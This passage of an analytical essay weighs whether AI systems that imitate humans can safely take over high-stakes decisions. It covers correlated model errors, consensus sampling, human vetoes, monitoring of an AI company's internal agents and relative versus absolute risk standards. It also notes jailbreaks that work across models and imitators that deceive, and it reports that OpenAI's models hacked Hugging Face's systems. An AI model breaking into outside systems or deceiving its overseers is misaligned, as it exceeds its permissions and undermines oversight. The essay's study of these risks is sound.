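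Taking the majority of repeated answers fails badly in a task much closer to imitating people. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of real American voters and asked how each had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The model was right 82% to 85% of the time. When they asked five times, it gave the same answer every time for over 99% of the voters, so taking the majority answer left nearly all the errors in place.

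This consistency is also a sign of poor imitation, since two people with the same age, education and politics do not always vote alike.

### How alike are the errors of different AI models?

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so their opinions are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

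Some wrong answers are tempting enough that people might choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The study tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. To measure how differently two models write, it checked how much a compression program could shorten one model's text by reusing patterns from the other's. On a scale where 0 means no more shared error than chance, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently therefore reduced shared error beyond chance by about half but did not eliminate it.

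Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err on the same cases. A panel of *k* members with average correlation *r* is worth about

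*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for the nine models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent errors would have made this about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

When the models all make the same "error" here, the crowd may sometimes have been wrong. But on another test with fixed answers, the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes, so disputed answers can't fully explain the shared errors.

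Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between two people's errors. If two checkers each err with probability *p*, both err with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), which gives these results for *p* = 1%:

| Two checkers | Correlation of errors | Both err |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
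| Two people | 0.08 to 0.16 | About 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 600 |
| Two different AI models | 0.33 to 0.39 | About 1 in 300 to 1 in 250 |
| Two identical copies | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because the models in these tests were wrong far more than 1% of the time and the correlation may be different for rare errors. The rows still suggest that a second person is a much weaker check than the simple multiplication implies, and that a second AI model is weaker still.

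Most of Kohli's models are now old, but newer results support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

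The largest reported gap between people and models is less convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus what happened, so a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. He also suggests that the models inherited human biases, because people's errors before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across topics to the models' errors, though this comparison covers only five topics. If he is right, a human reviewer would share some of the models' mistakes.

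None of these studies involved a military crisis or a decision about dangerous research. They measured how models answer questions, which may differ from how models act.

### Choosing whom to copy

Developers could copy only careful people, which would exclude demonstrators known to be reckless and perhaps those who want to do harm. Showing that the rest are careful enough is much harder. An officer would have to handle about 3,000 simulated alarms in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that her error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and she would know that the alarms were simulated.

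Selection can also make the demonstrators too similar. If all of them passed the same test, they may share any weakness the test missed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) hints at this problem in AI models, finding that adding a reviewer from another model family did not reduce shared errors. The useful differences came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that tended to give one, in either order. The study compared only six arrangements, but it suggests choosing checkers that make different errors from one another, as well as few errors.

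### Copying a whole group

Training an imitator on a group's final decisions, such as a safety board's rulings, seems better than copying the chair alone, because those decisions include the effects of dissent and vetoes. If one member regularly stopped bad proposals, the imitator would learn that the board rejects such proposals, even if it never saw the arguments.

However, a board makes far fewer decisions than its members do, so an imitator of the board would have less to learn from. It would also copy the group's shared mistakes, such as accepting damaged seals if it learned from the NASA reviews that did so. And it might be unable to handle a problem that the board would have solved by calling in an outside expert.

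Developers could instead imitate every member of the group and let the imitators debate. This keeps the group's structure, but the imitators need to disagree as the real members do, and the simulated players in the Taiwan war game rarely disagreed.

Qi and colleagues found that a simulated group can also exaggerate the divisions between people. Claude made the gap between men's and women's votes about three times as large as it really was. In all three elections, an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community more than doubled the largest error for any such group, though one of the increases was not statistically significant. Simulated members may therefore disagree less than real people would, or divide more along stereotyped lines.

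### Acting only when every demonstrator might

A stricter method takes each action only as often as the most reluctant demonstrator would. This applies the lowest-probability rule from the formal guarantees to several people instead of several guesses about one person. The consensus sampling algorithm of Kalai and colleagues does this in its strictest setting, which allows one attempt per decision.

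Suppose imitators of three officers would respond to an alarm by escalating 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, and by waiting otherwise. The combined system escalates 0.1% of the time, so one reckless officer can no longer cause an escalation alone. It waits 90% of the time and abstains the other 9.9%. Trying again after an abstention cuts abstentions to about 1% and raises escalation only to 0.11%.

The method still doesn't protect against a mistake that all three officers share, and an attacker may be able to cause one. Kalai and colleagues note that some "jailbreaks", messages that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models.

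The strictest setting also lets a single hostile or extremely timid model block everything. For longer outputs, such as a written plan, even harmless models may rarely assign much probability to the same text, so the system could abstain most of the time. The guarantee also covers each request separately, so it doesn't rule out a war that starts through ten small steps, each of which all three officers might have taken.

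### Leaving people a veto

Suppose a human reviewer can block any of the imitator's decisions and misses one catastrophic error in 100, independently of the imitator. At a million decisions a year, the reviewer cuts the 63% annual risk from the earlier example to about 1%, which is still ten times the risk at 1,000 decisions a year without a reviewer.

One person working 2,000 hours a year would have about 7 seconds for each of the million decisions. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 83 full-time reviewers. A government could easily afford them, but their reviews would remove much of the speed that made the imitator attractive, and ten minutes may be too long when missiles seem to be on their way.

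Keeping the reviewers attentive is harder. With a one-in-a-million error rate, 83 reviewers would together see an average of one catastrophic proposal a year. Each safe result would make them trust the next proposal more, much as each shuttle's safe return reassured NASA. Their errors would also not be fully independent of the imitator's, because they would see the same data and the imitator learned from people like them. A veto also can't help when the imitator fails to raise an alarm, because there is no proposal to block.

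A veto is most useful when reviewers get information from a separate source and have to examine only a few decisions. But then a person or another system has to pick out the dangerous decisions.

### Predicting instead of copying

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system for this job in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents. They argue that copying people is the wrong starting point. People have goals and sometimes deceive others to reach them, so a system that imitates people may do the same. Its developers can't foresee every context in which this would happen. They also doubt that such a system would stay at a human level, because it learns from a huge number of people, can use software tools, and can share information among its copies much faster than people can talk.

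An imitator is also a poor adviser. When someone asks it whether an experiment is safe, it predicts what a person would say, and that person may be mistaken or lying.

A proposed alternative, the "Scientist AI", estimates how likely statements are to be true. One part generates possible explanations of the data, and another uses them to calculate the probability of an answer. Given a missile warning, it would estimate the chance that missiles are really coming, without choosing a response. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause a specified harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

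The limit would have to account for the number of actions. If the guardrail allows every action with a risk of up to one in a million, a million such actions could carry a total risk of 63%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the predictor's safety. Its training data would record most text as claims. For example, if a company called its laboratory safe, the data would record that the company said so, and the predictor would have to work out whether it was true. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have no direct incentive to learn to manipulate people.

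Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000 (invented figures), the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious deception would require many coordinated false answers. But they have not measured either number, and they do not yet provide an algorithm for labeling the data.

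The proof is about hidden goals and does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor with no hidden goals could still give a false missile alarm a 90% chance of being real and help start a war. It would have no more nuclear crises to learn from than an imitator does. If every ministry consulted the same predictor, they would all get the same wrong estimate. The proof also does not cover several interacting predictors.

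Even so, the proposed predictor has one clear advantage over imitators that replace officials. If it only gives advice, people still make the decision, so the second officer, the committee and the threat of punishment can stay in place. That advantage disappears if operators connect the predictor to software that acts on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possible use, and their proof does not show that the resulting system would be safe.

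## How much risk is acceptable, and is matching humans the right standard?

Advisers, vetoes and panels of different models can make an AI system's decisions safer, but none eliminates the risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Under a relative standard, the risk is acceptable if it is no higher than when humans decide. Under an absolute standard, it must be below a fixed level, regardless of how risky human decisions are.

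The relative and absolute standards can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose the officers who now handle missile warnings run a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, an AI that imitates them would run a 0.9% risk, and the absolute limit is 0.1% (all invented figures). The relative standard would allow the imitator to replace the officers, but the absolute standard would not, even though the officers are more dangerous.

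### The careful and competent driver

Britain has put a relative standard for self-driving cars into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". That definition is vague, so the government has to publish principles for judging the cars. Under Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles*, their first aim is that authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The second aim, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, is that British roads should be safer with these cars than without them. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government was consulting on a draft in June 2026.

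The first aim sets the standard at a good human driver rather than the average one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. To use invented figures, suppose everyone drives the same distance and the worst tenth of drivers cause half of all fatal crashes. A car that only matched the other nine tenths would then cause 44% fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average driver.

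A similar rule for missile warnings would compare an AI imitator with someone like Stanislav Petrov, not with the average officer. But regulators have crash statistics for millions of drivers, while there have been too few nuclear crises to tell whether an officer who handled one well was careful or lucky.

The second aim concerns total harm. If self-driving cars as safe as the careful drivers in this example replaced all the other drivers, but cheap rides doubled traffic, deaths would rise by about 11% even though each trip would be much safer.

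Other industries use relative standards too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a European transport rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones. AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and some baseline, but they don't agree on the baseline. Some compare their model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

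### Fixed limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, has one of the best-known absolute standards. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth.

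The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two numerical goals for limiting the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. These goals are in a policy statement, not a regulation, though they have influenced the regulations.

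The NRC goals are percentages of other risks, but they work like fixed limits when the question is whether to replace people, because they don't depend on how safely people would do the same job. Accidents of all kinds kill roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, which makes the first goal about 1 in 2 million a year.

Aviation regulators limit the failure rate of the machine rather than the risk to a person. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing only if they occur less than once per billion flight hours, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for over 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

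| Standard | Limit |
|---|---|
| HSE, worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| HSE, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per year |
| HSE, one accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| NRC, prompt death near a plant | About 1 in 2 million per year |
| FAA, catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The row on accidents that kill 50 or more people matters most for civilization-scale decisions. The limits on risk to an individual count 50 deaths in one accident the same as 50 separate deaths, while HSE's limit for large accidents reflects that society finds the single accident harder to accept.

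### Numbers for advanced AI

In May 2024, 16 technology companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define when severe risks from their AI would become intolerable. Most proposals since then have explained how to set a limit without naming one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. It recommends that companies use such limits mainly to set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, because abilities are easier to measure than risks.

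Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend wide safety margins and comparisons with a suitable base case, but explicitly draw no red lines. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise offers indicators for regulators to monitor instead of a single threshold.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a sample limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The example is meant to show the format. As an actual limit it would be very loose, since it would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack in ten years. According to the same paper, no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind. Later in 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's safety policy a score of 0% on whether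 it stated its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do but not how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed much stricter limits. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from one in 10 million per year as the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction would be far worse, so he sets its acceptable risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. With 8 billion people alive, those limits correspond to 80 and 8 expected deaths per year, which is not extreme for a technology used worldwide.

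HSE's limit for a member of the public would be far too weak here. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per year would just meet the limit if people faced no other risk, and would add up to about 1% per century. The limit covers the risk to each living person and does not count the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

Russell concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) gives a factor of 10 million to 50 million. Both figures compare a yearly limit with forecasts for which he gives no period. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made one of these forecasts, a 25% chance of catastrophic harm. If we spread that risk evenly over 20 years (a period chosen only for illustration) and treat all of it as a risk of extinction, it comes to about 1.4% per year, or 1.4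 million to 14 million times Russell's limits.

If the forecasts are roughly right, the risk is far above his limits. But Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If he is right, a strict limit may be of little use, because nobody could tell whether a system meets it.

### If people would decide anyway

Somebody has to respond to a missile warning. If the AI doesn't, a person will, and that person may be wrong too. The risk that an imitator adds is therefore

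risk with the imitator − risk with the people it replaces.

If an AI that imitates humans poses the same risk as the humans it replaces, it adds no risk. This replacement argument is the best case for judging the AI's risk relative to that of humans. It resembles the "but for" test that Koessler and colleagues discuss, which depends on whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

An absolute limit that applies only to machines can lead to more deaths. In the invented example above, rejecting the imitator leaves the officers in charge and the yearly risk at 1% instead of 0.9%. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, rejecting the imitator adds 800,000 expected deaths a year.

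The argument for accepting human-level risk works only if people would otherwise have made the same decisions. Developers sometimes use a looser version, in which another company would take their place. Anthropic removed a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to Prothom Alo, it reasoned that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry.

That may be true, but the same reasoning can excuse everyone. Suppose five companies are each ready to build the same dangerous system. Each can correctly claim that it adds no risk, because the other four would go ahead without it. If all five act on this, they build the system and none fails the "but for" test. The comparison should therefore be with what would happen if all the companies that could stop together did so.

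### When the human risk is already too high

Assume, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance per year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each person's risk of dying in it is

0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 per year.

This is ten times HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. No regulator would knowingly let a factory do that to its neighbors, yet a perfect copy of the people who now control the weapons would carry the same risk. (Nobody knows the true figure, and the nuclear record so far can't rule out 1%.)

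Reducing the chance of this war to 0.1% per year would bring each person's risk down to the limit. But a war that kills 800 million people would still be five times as likely as HSE allows for an industrial accident that kills 50.

A defender of the relative standard can reply that this is a reason to make war less likely. If the only choice is between officers and an imitator with the same risk, it gives no reason to keep the officers, because keeping them wouldn't save any lives.

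This is correct, but governments usually have more than two options. They could add an independent sensor, give officers more time, or take some missiles off high alert. Under the ALARP principle, they would have to take every such step that was reasonably practicable. The relative standard alone would not require any of these steps, because a government already meets it if its AI system is no riskier than its officers.

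The relative standard can also slip over time. Ziosi and colleagues cite a concern about a "boiling frog" effect, in which developers keep comparing new models with recent ones while the total risk rises unnoticed. If each model is 10% riskier than whatever it replaced, which a regulator might consider close enough, the tenth replacement is 2.6 times as risky as the original human decision-makers. A government can prevent this by always comparing new models with those people. It would have to measure their performance before replacing them, since afterwards there might be nobody left with the same training.

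### Decisions nobody would otherwise have made

Because imitators are fast and cheap, they may make new decisions as well as take over human ones. If an imitator takes over 1,000 dangerous decisions a year and makes another 9,000 that nobody would have made, nine tenths of its risk is new. The replacement argument covers only the first 1,000, because the alternative to the rest was doing nothing.

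One reply is that the extra decisions also bring benefits. More experiments could mean more cures, and some of the extra decisions, such as additional inspections, could reduce the total risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers this trade-off more generally, asking what chance of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth and how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk.

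This is a reasonable way to think about new activities, but it is a different argument. It justifies the risk by the benefits, so somebody has to show that they are large enough, and it no longer helps that each decision is as safe as a human's. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to dangerous decisions under great uncertainty. A tenfold error in the estimated risk can easily reverse the result.

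The relative standard can still hold despite this objection if it applies to total risk per year, much as the second aim of the British law applies to roads as a whole. An imitator that made more decisions would then have to be safer at each one.

### Who agreed, and who answers for it?

Regulators usually set stricter limits for people who have not chosen a risk. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) explains that some caution in limits for the public is appropriate because the risk is involuntary. Workers can at least ask for higher pay or quit, but nobody can opt out of the risk of nuclear war.

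Russell makes this objection to AI developers in Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026). He calls it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

The problem is older than AI and remains even when the risk is very low. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first atomic test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction, which could have killed everyone, were slightly less than one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, even that risk amounted to roughly 770 expected deaths, and almost nobody outside the project knew there was a decision to make. Max Tegmark of MIT now wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of their systems in the same way, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned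 to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Such a calculation would inform the public about the size of the risk without giving them a say in whether to take it.

People never agreed to the human decision-makers either. Farmers in Brazil had no vote on the Soviet and American officers who could have started a nuclear war. Lack of consent is therefore an objection to both human and AI decision-makers, and doesn't by itself favor the humans.

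When a decision moves from officials to a private developer, the risk from humans is somewhat easier to accept than the same risk from AI, because voters can at least remove a government. Citizens can also approve a shift to AI through their legislature, as Britain's did for self-driving cars. But foreigners who would die in the same catastrophe would still have no say.

An AI that imitates humans would also be harder to hold accountable. India dismissed the three officers it blamed for its accidental missile launch. Dismissing an imitator would not punish it, and its developer, its operator and the people it copied could each blame the others.

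British law shows that legislators can assign responsibility for an automated system in advance. Under the new rules, a company is responsible for how an authorised car drives. If the car has no human in charge, a licensed operator must also keep it roadworthy and respond to breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* adds that companies must disclose safety data and face criminal penalties if they don't. A government could impose similar duties on whoever supplies an imitator for its warning centers.

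These duties would work well for near-misses but poorly for the catastrophe itself, because there might be no courts left to enforce them. The same is true of human officers, so people and imitators differ less in accountability than it first seems. Both have to be held accountable through inspections and near-misses, and an imitator would need an organization that someone could punish for hiding its near-misses.

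### No second chance

A car crash kills a few people, and investigators can find the fault and correct it in every similar car. A self-driving car may therefore start out with some unknown faults and become safer. After a catastrophe that destroys civilization, there may be nobody left to make corrections. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that we should therefore tolerate considerably less risk of such a catastrophe than of a skyscraper collapsing. A 1 in 16 chance of collapse per year was unacceptable even for a single building, the Citicorp Center in New York.

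One can again reply that people are in the same position. Officers can't learn from a war that kills everyone, but they can learn from false alarms, and so could the developers of an imitator. Developers could even correct every copy at once, which no army can do with its officers.

They could also learn from smaller disasters, but planning on this would be reckless. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* recounts a conversation in which Russell said that the head of one AI company did not expect governments to act before a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and considered such a disaster the best case. By Russell's figures, Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and Covid-19 about 20 million. Nothing guarantees that the first serious AI disaster will be closer in scale to Chernobyl, or that it will come before an irreversible one.

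The reply also misses a difference in what we know. People have handled nuclear weapons for decades, while a new imitator has no record at all. Suppose our best guess is that it is exactly as dangerous as the officers, but there is a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous and a 10% chance that it is ten times safer (invented figures). Its expected risk, as a multiple of theirs, is

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81.

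An imitator's risk could be lower or higher than it seems. These possibilities don't cancel out, because a risk can fall only to zero but can rise a great deal. If cars were more dangerous than they seemed, engineers would soon notice and could take them off the road, but with rare catastrophes they might not find out in time. So on these numbers, an imitator that seems as safe as a person is nearly twice as dangerous on average. It would have to seem about 45% safer than a person to be equally safe on average, which supports the safety margins that Raman and colleagues recommend.

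### Combining the two standards

The relative standard seems right as a minimum for decisions that people would make anyway. It should use careful and competent people as the baseline, count the total risk per year and include a margin for what we don't know. But it should not be the only test. If the human risk is above a fixed limit, a government should take every reasonably practicable step to bring the risk down toward that limit, whether or not it uses an imitator.

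New decisions need to meet the absolute standard from the start, because without the AI their risk would have been zero.

Neither standard covers cases where nobody can measure the risk. Engineers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so they test its parts and calculate how often combinations of them will fail. There is no accepted way to do this for an officer's judgment, or for the judgment of a system that copies an officer.

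The result depends on who bears the burden of proof. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell wants developers to demonstrate safety before release, as manufacturers of aircraft and medicines must. The officers never passed such a test either, and would probably fail it for lack of evidence. But they are already in place, and replacing them with something equally unproven would do harm if the replacement turned out to be worse. Until someone can show that an imitator is safer, this is a reason to leave existing decisions with people and hold off on new ones.

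## Does the answer differ for AI research, weapons and government?

It is easiest to leave decisions with people where people still make them. AI companies have already handed much of their daily research to their models. Some governments have promised that people will continue to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but a few armed drones can already strike targets on their own. The best-known AI system in public office, Albania's minister for procurement, seems to have made no decisions so far.

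### What AI companies have handed over

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its model Claude does. The figures use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

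By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. The jump may overstate the change, since much of the work could have been just short of level 4 in February.

Claude also rated its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models then assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its contribution, those models probably do too.

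People still make the civilization-scale decisions in AI research, which are whether to train a more powerful model, release it or stop. Claude has taken over many of the smaller decisions. About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time, and the company analyzed more than a billion of their decisions from August alone. Nothing in these figures suggests that Claude makes the larger decisions.

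To keep the total risk from a billion decisions a month below 0.1% per year, the average risk per decision would have to be below about 1 in 12 trillion. Almost all of these decisions are surely harmless, like which file to open, so it matters more whether the few dangerous ones are caught. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked roughly 21,000 of the decisions that Anthropic analyzed, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people receive about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000. A person would probably never see a dangerous transcript that the software ranked low.

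Developers also train these agents with rewards, so the agents don't purely imitate humans. But even perfect copies of the company's researchers would make far more decisions than the researchers could. Applying the relative standard to each decision separately would therefore miss most of the added risk.

### Would a copied researcher stop when a rival is close?

The demonstrators would be staff at a few competing companies, whose record is short and mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

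OpenAI's pause is real evidence of restraint, because a company that pauses while its rivals keep working risks falling behind. But OpenAI stopped only after its models had broken into another company's computers, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop beforehand. An imitator trained on such decisions would probably learn to keep going while a rival is close, and to pause once something has visibly gone wrong. This is good enough for accidents that a company can clean up afterward, but it would not help if the first serious accident were irreversible.

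The same people often call for more caution than they practice. In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also favored slowing down, but he and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the companies could manage the pace themselves. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

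A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because in the race model each team cuts its safety level even though both would be better off if neither did. A faithful copy of the company's researchers would do the same. It might write a persuasive essay in favor of a slowdown and then start the next training run, so developers who relied on the essay to predict its actions would be badly wrong.

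The most cautious people may also disappear from the training data. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives." If 5 of a hypothetical company's 100 researchers resigned rather than work on a dangerous training run, the records of that run would come only from the other 95, and an imitator trained on those records would have no example of anyone refusing. An imitator trained on Coxon's whole career could in principle learn that the right response is to quit, but a company would be unlikely to keep using an imitator that quits.

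An imitator might also copy how its demonstrators divide their resources. In one week in July, Anthropic spent about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work. In the part of that research and development driven by AI systems, the safety share was about 12%. The company warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. But if 6% is too little, an imitator that learned from these records how to divide the budget would make the same mistake.

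Agreements and inspections could improve this record. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. People have found it easier to hold back when they could check on their rivals, and this might work for AI companies too. However, an imitator trained on records from 2026 would have almost no examples of researchers working under such an agreement.

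### Which research errors can a company undo?

A company can stop a training run or delete a model that it still controls, but it can't recall a model that others have copied or make rivals forget a published method.

Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose an AI system writes a faulty safety test for its successor. The successor passes, and then helps write the tests for the model after that. By the time somebody finds the fault, the company may have to rebuild several generations of models, which would be painful with a rival close behind. Most errors in AI research are therefore reversible at first, but get harder to reverse the longer they go unnoticed.

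### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, and presented it as a step forward on AI safety and risk (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

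The two presidents' statement covers only the decision itself. But a president with a few minutes to decide depends on what warning systems and advisers report. In 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation because William Odom had told him that missiles were coming. The statement would allow an AI to take Odom's place, or even Brzezinski's, as long as a person made the final choice.

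France and Britain have made a broader promise to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would seem to include the advice. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, mentions both promises. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear forces, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar such systems from independently starting a decision to use nuclear weapons.

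According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Those against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

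Four of these governments had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so their opposition doesn't mean they want machines to launch them. They may object to letting others set the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American delegation's fear that a companion resolution would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology." Outsiders have no way to check the promises of human control. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the nuclear one only asks states to report on their policies voluntarily.

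At a U.N. weapons conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Do these promises rest on reliability or responsibility?

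If people should make lethal decisions because they make fewer mistakes than machines, an AI that imitates them and makes equally few mistakes is just as acceptable. But accuracy alone cannot qualify a machine if the reason is that somebody has to answer for the deaths.

The General Assembly's reasons mostly concern faults of AI, such as malfunctions, hacking, biased training data and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). Better engineering might fix many of these. In experiments, a model's use of nuclear weapons changed with a deadline or the language of its reasoning, which suggests that the General Assembly's distrust is justified for now.

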